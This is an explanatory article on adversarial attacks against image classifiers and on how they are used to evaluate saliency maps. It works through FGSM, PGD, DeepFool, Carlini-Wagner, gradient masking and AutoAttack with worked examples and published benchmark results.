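# Adversarial attacks on image classifiers and their use in testing saliency maps

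## Image classifiers, saliency maps and decisive pixels

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "sheep". Most current ones are neural networks with millions of numerical settings, and nobody can tell why a picture got its label by reading them. A common response is to make a saliency map, also called an attribution map, which gives every pixel in an image a score meant to show how much it matters to the prediction.

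An adversarial attack is a small change to an image, computed to make a classifier give a different answer. Researchers use these attacks to test saliency maps because the maps are hard to check. If a map correctly marks the pixels that decide a prediction, changing those pixels should alter the prediction more easily than changing others, and an attack is a systematic way to make such changes.

### Scores, margins and gradients

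A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. Each pixel in a colour image has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, becomes a list of 150,528 numbers. Each number ranges from 0 (dark) to 255 (bright), or from 0 to 1 after rescaling.

The network turns this list into one score per class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. A function called softmax then usually converts the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. A class can therefore gain probability merely because the scores of other classes fall, as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) pointed out in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

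The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. Suppose a photograph scores 9.1 for "husky", 7.4 for "wolf" and less for everything else. The margin is then 1.7. The prediction flips, meaning the predicted class changes, once the margin falls below zero. Lowering the husky score or raising the wolf score far enough will flip it.

The gradient of a score has one entry for each number in the image, giving the rate at which the score changes when that number alone changes by a tiny amount. For a linear classifier, whose score is S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, the gradient is the list of weights w. A deep network is far from linear, but its gradient at a given image still gives a good approximation of how the score responds to small changes in that image. Back-propagation computes all 150,528 entries in one backward pass through the network. The gradient of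 the margin is the husky gradient minus the wolf gradient, so a map drawn from the husky score alone omits the wolf score's effect on whether the label flips.

### How the maps are made

The oldest gradient method, used by Simonyan and colleagues, takes the gradient of the class score directly and keeps, for each pixel, the largest absolute value among its three colour channels. The resulting maps look speckled and can miss very important pixels. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the one-variable example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is a standard network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, even though the output depends only on x.

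In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) reduced the speckle in gradient maps. They noticed that gradients change sharply between images that look identical to a person, so they added random noise to many copies of the image and averaged the gradient maps. Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, treats the flat spots. It starts from a reference image x′, usually black, moves in a straight line to the real image x, and adds up the gradients on the way:

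scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores then sum exactly to the difference between the network's output on the real image and its output on the black one. The factor in front also makes every black pixel score zero. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background, where such a map can never highlight the ball.

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass by discarding negative values at every ReLU. Its maps were the sharpest in Smilkov and colleagues' comparison, but they often failed on images with plain backgrounds.

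Grad-CAM uses a layer near the end of the network, where the image is represented as a stack of coarse grids, each showing where a learned pattern occurs. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids together and sets negative values to zero. When enlarged to the size of the image, the result highlights a blurry region rather than individual pixels. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) caution in their review of this family of methods, *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, that gradients measure local sensitivity and not necessarily causal contribution.

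Occlusion methods need no gradients. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered parts of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. LIME divides the image into patches, greys out random combinations of them, and fits a linear model to the classifier's responses. Each patch's weight in that model is its score. RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) darkens the image with thousands of random coarse patterns and averages the patterns, giving more weight to those that left the class probability high.

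Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the whole class score over the pixels by working backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides each unit's share of the score among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed.

These methods produce different maps for the same network and image. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) compared maps across 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled images. The average correlation between different methods' maps was 0.48 for the network ResNet-50 and 0.22 for another, ConvNeXt-Tiny. Maps that differ this much cannot all rank the pixels correctly by the same measure, but to some extent the methods measure different things.

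### Three meanings of "decisive"

A pixel, or a group of pixels, can decide a prediction in at least three senses. It is necessary if removing it changes the prediction. It is sufficient if the classifier makes the same prediction with every other pixel removed. It is sensitive if a small change to it would change the prediction. Simonyan and colleagues used the sense of sensitivity when they interpreted a large gradient as marking the pixels that need the least change to affect the score the most.

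Two small examples show that necessity, sufficiency and sensitivity to small changes can differ. If the score is the smaller of two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, setting either to zero brings the score to zero, so both are necessary, but a tiny change affects the score only if it is made to x₁. Sundararajan and colleagues note that integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit here, while a method from game theory splits it evenly, and they call preferring one result "somewhat subjective". If the score is instead the larger of two inputs, both equal to 1, either input alone is enough to keep the score at 1, so neither is necessary.

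*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compares two kinds of saliency map on ImageNet pictures that contain several instances of one object, such as several dogs. A sensitivity-based method marks every instance, because each influences the output. The paper's own maps differ because its method looks for pixels that are sufficient for the classification, not because it fails to locate the objects.

A classifier can also be sensitive to pixels in empty parts of an image. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, studied handwritten digits drawn in white on black. A white stroke in the empty patch to the upper left of a 7 would make it resemble a 9. Blacking out that patch changes nothing because it is already black, but brightening it can change the classifier's prediction.

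### Why people and object outlines cannot settle the matter

A saliency map is faithful if its scores match each pixel's real influence on the classifier, regardless of what people expect to see. An obvious check is whether the map highlights the object. In the pointing game, for instance, a map counts as a hit if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box a person drew around the object.

But the classifier may rely on pixels outside the object. Petsiuk and colleagues imagine a network that labels a picture "car" partly because of the road. A faithful map would highlight the road, and a test that scores the map against a box around the car would count that as an error. The same would happen with a network that detects cows by the grass around them. Sundararajan and colleagues found a milder case in a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, where their map also highlighted the leaf underneath.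 Nieradzik and colleagues add that even a perfect outline of the object is the wrong target for a map, because the pixels inside it do not matter equally and one part of the object may be enough for the label.

Box-based scores are still used. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports them while acknowledging that people can annotate where an object is but not what evidence a model relied on.

A tidy saliency map is easier to read than a speckled one, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the speckle in gradient maps might accurately describe the network, with scattered pixels really being central to its decisions.

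### The deletion and insertion tests

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed to leave people out and experiment on the classifier. Their deletion test runs as follows:

1. Record the probability of the predicted class on the intact image.
2. Set the highest-scoring pixels in the map to black and record the probability again.
3. Continue with the next-highest group, until the whole image is black.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve (AUC).

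If a saliency map is faithful, deleting pixels in the map's order, most important first, should make the class probability fall quickly, leaving a small area under the probability curve. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

On ImageNet with ResNet-50, RISE had the best deletion score, 0.108, compared with 0.122 for LIME, 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for a sliding occlusion window. It also had the best insertion score, 0.727, compared with 0.694 for LIME. However, RISE builds its maps by darkening pixels, which is also how the deletion test scores them.

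#### Altered images are unlike the training images

A photograph with a third of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in an ordinary training set. This difference between altered images and training images is called distribution shift, and it makes a drop in the classifier's probability hard to interpret. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that the probability may drop because the evidence was removed or because the altered image is unlike the training images. They could not think of an experiment that separated errors in the saliency map from errors in the network or artefacts of the alteration, so they turned to axioms instead.

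Altering an image can also add evidence for a class. Petsiuk and colleagues observed that a classifier may label an oval region pasted onto a plain canvas as "balloon", so they used a blurred canvas for insertion. They did not blur for deletion, because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

Nieradzik and colleagues ran the deletion test on a map of random noise. Averaged over three datasets and five networks, the noise scored 0.302 and Grad-CAM scored 0.310, which is slightly worse because lower is better. The gap is too small, compared with the variation between settings, to show that noise beats Grad-CAM, but a sound test should rank noise clearly last.

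Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured distribution shift directly, using the distance between each altered image and its nearest neighbour in the network's internal representation. On average, about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far outside the normal range, whereas most of the deletion score came from the early, fairly normal images. Distribution shift therefore affects insertion more, and deletion's problems probably come more from the choice of replacement colour.

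#### The replacement colour favours some pixels

Removing a pixel means replacing its value, and the choice of replacement affects the result. Replacing pixels with black changes bright pixels much more than dark ones. Hsieh and colleagues point out that maps tuned to such a test often leave out important dark objects, such as a dark-coloured dog. They also prove that a pixel that already equals the replacement value contributes nothing to either test, however much the classifier depends on it.

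In a linear classifier, blackening pixel i lowers the score by wᵢxᵢ, its weight times its brightness. The first pixel blackened stays black through every later step, so its drop in score is counted the most times. The area under the score curve is therefore smallest when the pixels are blackened in descending order of wᵢxᵢ. For example, blackening a dark pixel with brightness 0.1 and weight 5 lowers the score by 0.5, while blackening a bright pixel with brightness 0.9 and weight 1 lowers it by 0.9. The bright pixel should go first, even though the score is five times as sensitive to the dark one.

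Now add random noise between 0 and 1 in place of black. The expected change is wᵢ/2, and brightness drops out. Picard and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE are optimal for a linear model under black, and that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal under noise. (Strictly, noise with a positive average raises the score wherever the weight is positive, so the order by weight would have to run backwards to minimise the area. That the best order depends on weight alone still holds.)

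Real networks show the same instability. Picard and colleagues applied the deletion test to more than 15 saliency methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images, and the ranking changed markedly with the replacement value. A method can also score well because it uses the same convention as the test. Hsieh and colleagues found that integrated gradients with a black reference image did much better when the test's replacement value was also close to black.

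Better replacements only partly solve the problem. A generative model can paint in something plausible, but Picard and colleagues describe a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. The generator replaces the snow with more snow, so the evidence remains. None of the existing replacements they tried both removed the information and kept the image normal. Their own replacement, an image computed separately for each network so that the network's second-to-last layer outputs zero, gave a better compromise.

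### Small attacks in place of removal

Hsieh and colleagues suggested using an adversarial attack instead of removing pixels. The attack is restricted to the pixels that the map marks, and the test measures the smallest change that flips the prediction. If the map is good, a small change to those pixels should be enough, while an attack restricted to the unmarked pixels should need a large one. This method needs no replacement colour and keeps the image close to the original. Nieradzik and colleagues moved each colour value up or down by 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is about the smallest change possible. They note that blacking out an image can also count as an attack with a very large permitted change.

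This corrects the bias in the linear example. Changing the dark pixel by ε moves the score by 5ε, while the same change to the bright pixel moves it by ε, so the dark pixel now ranks first.

Using an attack in place of removal also changes the question from which pixels are necessary to which are sensitive. For the function that goes flat after x = 1, removing the input at x = 2 changes the output from 1 to 0. An attack that can move x by only 0.1 has no effect, because the output doesn't change until x has moved by more than 1. So how closely an attack approximates removal depends on how large a change the tester allows.

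## Attacks that perturb the whole image

An attack limited to the pixels that a saliency map marks is an ordinary attack with one added restriction. The methods are easier to follow without that restriction, when every pixel may change. Tests of saliency maps use these methods with little modification. Nieradzik and colleagues, for example, built their test on the fast gradient sign method, which dates from 2014.

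### Two versions of the problem

The attack adds a perturbation δ to the image x, and a flip occurs when the margin m(x + δ) is negative. Every value in x + δ must stay between 0 and 1 for the result to be a valid image.

A fixed-budget attack starts from a limit ε on the size of δ and looks for the most damaging perturbation within it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the original class and L is a loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to y. The loss grows as the classifier's scores move away from y. Attacks use it to guide the search because it responds to every small adjustment to the image, while a change in the predicted class is all or nothing and gives no direction to follow.

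A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that flips the prediction:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to m(x + δ) < 0

The size of the perturbation is written ‖δ‖. In ℓ∞ it is the largest change to any one value, in ℓ2 it is the Euclidean length of the change, and in ℓ0 it is the number of pixels changed. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) treats the fixed-budget and minimum-norm versions of the attack as two ways of settling one trade-off, because a more confident wrong answer usually requires a larger perturbation. The minimum-norm version gives more information about an image. If the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer has size 0.02, an attack can succeed at any budget above 0.02 and at none below it.

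Both formulas describe untargeted attacks, which succeed if the classifier predicts any class other than y. A targeted attack aims for a chosen class t by lowering the loss for t instead of raising the loss for y. The smallest perturbation that changes the prediction to t is at least as large as the smallest one that changes it to any class other than y, because t is one of those classes.

Robustness researchers usually take y to be the correct label and count an attack as successful when the classifier mislabels the image. A saliency map explains the predicted class, whether or not it is correct. The correct label and the predicted class are the same for images that the classifier gets right before the attack.

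### Four pixels by hand

Take a linear classifier with two classes and an image of four grey pixels, all at 0.5. The margin is

m(x) = 4x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 1.4

which comes to 2 − 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.4 = 0.6.

Suppose no pixel may change by more than ε. The best attack changes each pixel by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the margin, so x₂ goes up and the other three go down. The margin falls by 4ε + 2ε + ε + ε = 8ε and reaches zero at ε = 0.6/8 = 0.075. The image is then (0.425, 0.575, 0.425, 0.425), and any larger ε flips the label.

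In ℓ2, the best direction is along the weight vector, because a step of a given length changes a linear score most in that direction. The weight vector has length √(16 + 4 + 1 + 1) = √22, about 4.69, so the smallest change that flips the classification has length 0.6/4.69, or about 0.128. The pixels change by roughly −0.109, +0.055, −0.027 and −0.027. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows that, for any linear classifier, the size of the smallest flip is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights for ℓ∞, and by the Euclidean length of the weights for ℓ2.

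An attack that changes only the first pixel must lower it by 0.6/4 = 0.15, from 0.5 to 0.35. This is twice the largest change to any pixel in the ℓ∞ attack, but it leaves the other three pixels unchanged.

Random noise is much less effective, since only one of the 16 ways to move four pixels up or down by 0.075 brings the margin to zero. The gap widens with the size of the image, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If an image has n values and the average absolute weight is a, changing each value by ε to match the sign of its weight moves the score by εan, which is proportional to n. Changes with random signs mostly cancel, so their typical effect grows only with √n. For an image of 150,528 values and weights of equal size, the matched perturbation moves the score about 388 times as far as a typical random one.

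### Why the gradient serves as both attack and map

In the four-pixel example, the gradient of the margin is (4, −2, 1, 1) at every image. The absolute values of its entries, 4, 2, 1 and 1, are the scores in the simplest saliency map, and reversing the signs of the entries gives the direction of attack, (−4, 2, −1, −1).

The ℓ2 attack changes each pixel by about 0.027 times its value in the saliency map. The ℓ∞ attack uses only the signs of the gradient, so it changes all four pixels by 0.075, and the perturbation doesn't show that the first pixel matters most. Changing the first pixel still lowers the margin the most, by 0.3, compared with 0.15 for the second and 0.075 for each of the other two.

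A deep network has a different gradient at every image, and most attacks follow the gradient of the loss, not of the margin. The two are closely related. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the gradient of cross-entropy as

∇L = −(1 − p)∇S + Σ pⱼ∇Sⱼ

where S and p are the score and probability of the original class and the sum runs over the other classes. If only one rival class has any noticeable probability, that probability is 1 − p, and the expression shrinks to −(1 − p)∇m. The loss gradient then points exactly opposite to the margin gradient.

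A gradient map of the margin and the first step of a gradient attack use the same gradient, so a test that attacks with small gradient steps will tend to favour gradient maps, at least while the network stays close to linear.

### The fast gradient sign method

Researchers had already found tiny perturbations that fooled image classifiers in 2013, but their search was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

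x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss for its class.
2. Back-propagate to get the gradient of the loss for every value in the image.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry and multiply by ε.
4. Add the result to the image and clip any value that has left the valid range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes.

For a linear classifier, FGSM gives the best possible ℓ∞ attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and an ε of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent. At the same ε, a neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4 per cent of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. An ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, was enough to change GoogLeNet's label for a photograph from ImageNet.

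The ℓ2 counterpart of the fast gradient sign method divides the gradient by its Euclidean length instead of taking the sign of each component. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists it as the fast gradient L2 method.

Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude step as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Many networks are made up of linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation directly by counting how many pieces lie along a straight line through the space of images. Original images and their FGSM versions lay on different pieces, and the FGSM direction crossed significantly more pieces than a random direction did. This counts against the explanation, but the attack can still work because it needs only enough of the gradient's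 signs to stay correct along the way. The finding also suggests that a gradient saliency map, which describes the network at one image, may no longer be accurate a short distance away.

### Projected gradient descent

If the gradient changes along the way, it makes sense to measure it more than once. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size α:

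x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

The symbol Π is the projection, which replaces an image outside the budget with the nearest one inside it. In ℓ∞, it clips each value. If a pixel starts at 0.5, ε is 0.03 and a step takes the pixel to 0.535, the projection sets it to 0.53. In ℓ2, the projection shortens the whole perturbation to length ε.

PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget. When it starts from the image itself, it is called the basic iterative method. A tester can restart PGD from several random points and keep any run that flips the label.

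The extra steps make PGD a stronger attack than FGSM. Mądry and colleagues attacked a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8 on the scale of 0 to 255. They had already trained this network on attacked images to make it resistant. It classified 87.3 per cent of untouched images correctly, 56.1 per cent after FGSM, 50.0 per cent after seven steps of PGD and 45.8 per cent after twenty. So for roughly ten images in every hundred, FGSM failed to cause a misclassification that was possible within the same budget. On a network for handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 93.2 per cent with 40 steps and one start to 89.3 per cent with 100 steps and 20 starts.

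Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The final losses were almost the same, but the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. This is a reason not to read a perturbation as a map of the important pixels, since a second run on the same image can raise the loss about as much with a quite different pattern.

The similar losses led Mądry and colleagues to conjecture that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD. The conjecture held up for their own networks but failed badly for some later ones because of gradient masking.

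### DeepFool

FGSM and PGD need a budget. DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation by treating the network as linear, solving the linear problem exactly and repeating:

1. For every rival class, compute the gap between its score and the score of the original class, and the difference between the two gradients.
2. Divide the gap by the length of that difference. This estimates the ℓ2 distance to the point where the rival would take over.
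3. Step to the nearest of these points, using the formula for a linear classifier.
4. If the label hasn't changed, start again from the new image.
5. Multiply the total perturbation by 1.02, so that it ends just past the boundary and not on it.

DeepFool moves the image toward the class with the nearest decision boundary, which is not always the class with the second-highest score. If the runner-up trails the top class by 0.6 and the gradients of their scores differ by a vector of length 2, the boundary between them is 0.3 away. If a third class trails by 1.0 but its gradient difference has length 5, its boundary is only 0.2 away, so DeepFool moves the image toward the third class.

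In the four-pixel example DeepFool finishes in one step. The overshoot leaves the margin at −0.012.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool's perturbations on GoogLeNet averaged 0.19 per cent of the length of the image, against 4.7 per cent for FGSM. The comparison favours DeepFool because it measures length in ℓ2, which FGSM does not minimize, and because it uses a single FGSM ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90 per cent of them. DeepFool is greedy and may miss the minimum, as its inventors acknowledge, so the length it returns is an upper limit on the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the classification.

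### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published their attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), with versions for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The ℓ2 version turns the requirement to flip the label into a penalty. In its untargeted form it solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(m(x + δ), −κ)

The first term keeps the perturbation small, and the second lowers the margin, but only down to −κ. With κ = 0, the second term has no further effect once the image reaches the decision boundary. A larger κ pushes the image past the boundary, so that another class scores clearly higher than the original. A targeted version replaces the margin with the highest score among the other classes minus the score of class t.

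The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to lowering the margin relative to keeping the perturbation small. In the four-pixel example, with κ = 0, any c below about 0.055 leaves the image short of the boundary. At c = 0.02, the search settles with a margin of 0.38. Any c above that threshold of about 0.055 takes the image to the boundary with the shortest possible perturbation, which has length 0.128. For a real network, nobody knows the right c beforehand, so the attack runs several times to find it, which makes it slow. According to Cinà and colleagues, most implementations allow 10,000 steps.

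The margin penalty has outlasted the rest of the method. PGD can use the negative margin as its loss instead of cross-entropy, and many papers call this the CW loss. This loss is computed from the scores without softmax, which helps against some of the defences described below.

### Attacks without gradients

White-box attacks such as PGD need access to the inside of the network. Black-box attacks need only its outputs.

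A score-based attack has access to the score or probability of every class. The best known is Square Attack, which uses random search. It repeatedly picks a square patch at a random position, pushes the patch's values to the limits of the budget, and queries the classifier for new scores. It keeps the change if the margin has fallen and discards it otherwise. The squares shrink as the search goes on.

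A decision-based attack uses only the classifier's predicted label. The boundary attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced in 2018, starts with an image that the classifier puts in a different class from the original, such as random noise. It then moves this image towards the original in small random steps, rejecting any step that brings back the original label. The image follows the boundary between the classes as it gets closer to the original.

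For the four-pixel classifier, such a search can start from an all-black image, which has a margin of −1.4 and so belongs to the other class. Brightening all four pixels together changes the label when they reach 0.35. That point is 0.3 from the original image in ℓ2, more than twice the minimum of 0.128, and the random steps have to reduce this distance.

An attacker can also run PGD on a substitute network and test the resulting images on the target. When Mądry and colleagues did this with an independently trained copy of their CIFAR-10 network, seven steps of PGD reduced the target's accuracy to 64.2 per cent, compared with 50.0 per cent when they ran the seven steps on the target itself.

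Black-box attacks are usually weaker for the same effort. Their advantage is that a misleading gradient cannot put them off course.

### Gradient masking

A classifier shows gradient masking when it resists attacks that follow its gradient but misclassifies images perturbed by other attacks. Small perturbations that change its prediction still exist, but following the gradient doesn't find them.

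The four-pixel classifier can acquire this property without any change to its decisions. Multiplying both class scores by 1,000 raises the margin at the original image to 600 but leaves the boundary where it was, so 0.075 per pixel still brings the image to it. But the probability of the other class is now below 10⁻²⁶⁰, which is stored as zero at the usual 32-bit precision. The factor 1 − p in the loss gradient becomes zero, as does every sign, and FGSM returns the image unchanged. A saliency map drawn from the probability would be blank for the same reason, though one drawn from the raw score would still work.

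Defensive distillation, an early method for making networks resistant to adversarial attacks, also proved weaker than it first appeared. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced its apparent strength to unusually large scores going into softmax. They modified a standard attack by scaling these scores down and making two other minor changes. The modified attack made the network assign a chosen wrong class to 96.4 per cent of handwritten digits, while changing 4.7 per cent of the pixels on average.

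Croce and Hein repeated the exercise on a network from 2019 whose gradient was zero in almost every entry. PGD with cross-entropy barely touched it until they divided the scores by a constant. Their lasting remedy was a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(S − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

The numerator is the margin, and dividing by the denominator cancels any scaling of the scores. With scores of 9.1 for "husky", 7.4 for "wolf" and 5.7 for the next class, the loss is −1.7/3.4 = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves it at −0.5, because the numerator and denominator grow by the same factor. The CW loss avoids softmax but still grows with the scores, so extreme scaling can in principle make it unreliable too.

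A loss that ignores scale helps only against this kind of gradient masking. A network's response can also be jagged or random, in which case the gradient is large but its direction doesn't help the attack.

### Why AutoAttack combines several attacks

By 2020 the literature held dozens of defences that had resisted the attacks of their own inventors and then fallen to somebody else's. Croce and Hein blamed badly chosen settings, unsuitable losses and reliance on a single kind of attack. They built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to adjust:

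- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, untargeted. Auto-PGD begins with a step size of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stalled, and goes back to the best image so far.
- Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, targeted in turn at the nine classes with the highest scores after the correct one.
- FAB, a white-box minimum-norm attack, aimed at the same nine classes.
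- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

The classifier's robust accuracy is the percentage of images that it classifies correctly and on which all four attacks fail.

Targeted runs are useful even though the test accepts any wrong class, because aiming at one class at a time keeps the search from settling on an unpromising class. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeted Auto-PGD matched or beat the untargeted version on 35 of 36 networks.

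Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 networks show why one attack is not enough. One network is from Mądry et al., and the others come from defences published in 2020 by Pang et al., Chan et al. and Xiao et al. The figures are the percentage of test images that each network still classified correctly under attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255.

| Network | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
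|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Chan | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

The Pang network has no resistance, but a tester who attacked it using only the cross-entropy loss would have rated it one of the most robust ever built. On the Xiao network, FAB failed on every image, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was the most successful single attack. The four attacks combined did better still because they succeeded on different images. On the Mądry network, the three white-box attacks agree to within half a percentage point, as one would hope when nothing hides the gradient.

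AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 networks, and for 13 of them the difference was more than 10 percentage points. Much of the improvement came from changing the loss function. On the 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, the best standard PGD attack with cross-entropy loss left an average accuracy of 54.84%. Auto-PGD with the same loss lowered this only to 54.00%, while Auto-PGD with the DLR loss lowered it to 48.53%.

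A failed attack is also hard to interpret in tests of saliency maps, because the highlighted pixels may be unimportant or the attack may have been too weak to exploit them. Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the classifier once on the altered image and checking that the label has changed.

### Measuring robustness in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust classifiers, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes. The leaderboard gives each classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest accuracy under any known attack, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). It includes the second figure because AutoAttack sometimes misses perturbations that would change a classifier's prediction.

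PGD is still a common substitute for AutoAttack because it needs less computation, and on current networks its results are fairly close. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) ran both attacks on ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench, using 1,000 photographs and a perturbation budget of 4/255. In a group of eleven classifiers, accuracy on unaltered images ranged from 69.6 to 79.1 per cent. It ranged from 42.3 to 56.1 per cent under 100 steps of PGD, and from 38.8 to 53.6 per cent under AutoAttack. The gap between the two attacks was 2.3 points for some networks and 6.0 for others, which was enough to change how the networks ranked. One network was 2.4 points ahead of another under PGD but 0.7 points behind it under AutoAttack.

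A shortened AutoAttack can give accuracies close to those from the full version. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) dropped FAB, cut the steps from 100 to 40 and used a quarter of the test images. Its accuracies were about half a percentage point higher than those on the leaderboard.

#### Comparing the attacks themselves

*AttackBench* ranks attacks by how small their perturbations are. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, each with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For each image, they took as the reference the smallest perturbation with which any attack changed the classifier's prediction. An attack scores 100 per cent if it always matches the reference, and its score falls as its perturbations get larger. For attacks with a fixed perturbation budget ε, they searched for the lowest ε at which the attack succeeded.

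Among ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD with targeted runs scored highest, at 97.6 per cent. FGSM scored 62.9, the Carlini–Wagner attack 62.5 and DeepFool 46.8, all among the worst. The low scores partly reflect limited computation. DeepFool stops as soon as the predicted class changes, after about 130 forward passes on average, and does not then reduce the perturbation. The Carlini–Wagner attack relies on repeated runs and was given only a fraction of its usual computation. Even so, DeepFool's perturbation may be much larger than the smallest one that changes the prediction. The leading attacks were DDN for ℓ2 and σ-zero for ℓ0, both newer minimum-norm methods.

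The same attack could also perform very differently between software libraries. On ImageNet in ℓ∞, Auto-PGD scored 97 per cent in one library and 39.1 per cent in its original code, and the two versions used different losses by default. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ1, which adds up the absolute changes, another library's version scored about 26 per cent and the original 90.9 per cent. The library version's default of five restarts used up the allowance before the search reached small budgets. A paper that names only its attack therefore omits the implementation, which can matter more than the choice of attack.

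#### Minimum-norm attacks in place of a single budget

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object that AutoAttack reports accuracy at only one ε and doesn't show how far it is from the best possible attack. They combined minimum-norm attacks into sets that measure accuracy at every ε. They chose the attacks using 17 resistant networks and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 passes per image, their set came at least as close as AutoAttack to the best known curve of accuracy against ε on 12 of the 13 networks in ℓ2 and on 10 in ℓ∞. At the single ε where AutoAttack is normally used in ℓ∞, AutoAttack was slightly stronger, by an average of 0.2 points.

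A network's ranking also depends heavily on how the size of a perturbation is measured. The CIFAR-10 network that ranked first in ℓ∞ was in the bottom half in ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2. Its training against ℓ∞ attacks, which make faint changes across the whole image, did not make it comparably resistant to larger changes in fewer places.

The smallest perturbation that a minimum-norm attack finds is an upper limit on the true minimum, and more computing can only lower it. Scionis and colleagues use this to save computation. If a quick attack shows that one network is weaker at every perturbation budget than another that has been attacked thoroughly, there is no need to continue. A quick attack that finds only large perturbations doesn't show that a network is stronger, because a longer attack might find smaller ones. Every attack in their collection relies on gradients, so they warn that the collection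 will misjudge networks that mask their gradients. AutoAttack fills this gap with Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

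## Attacks confined to a few pixels or one region

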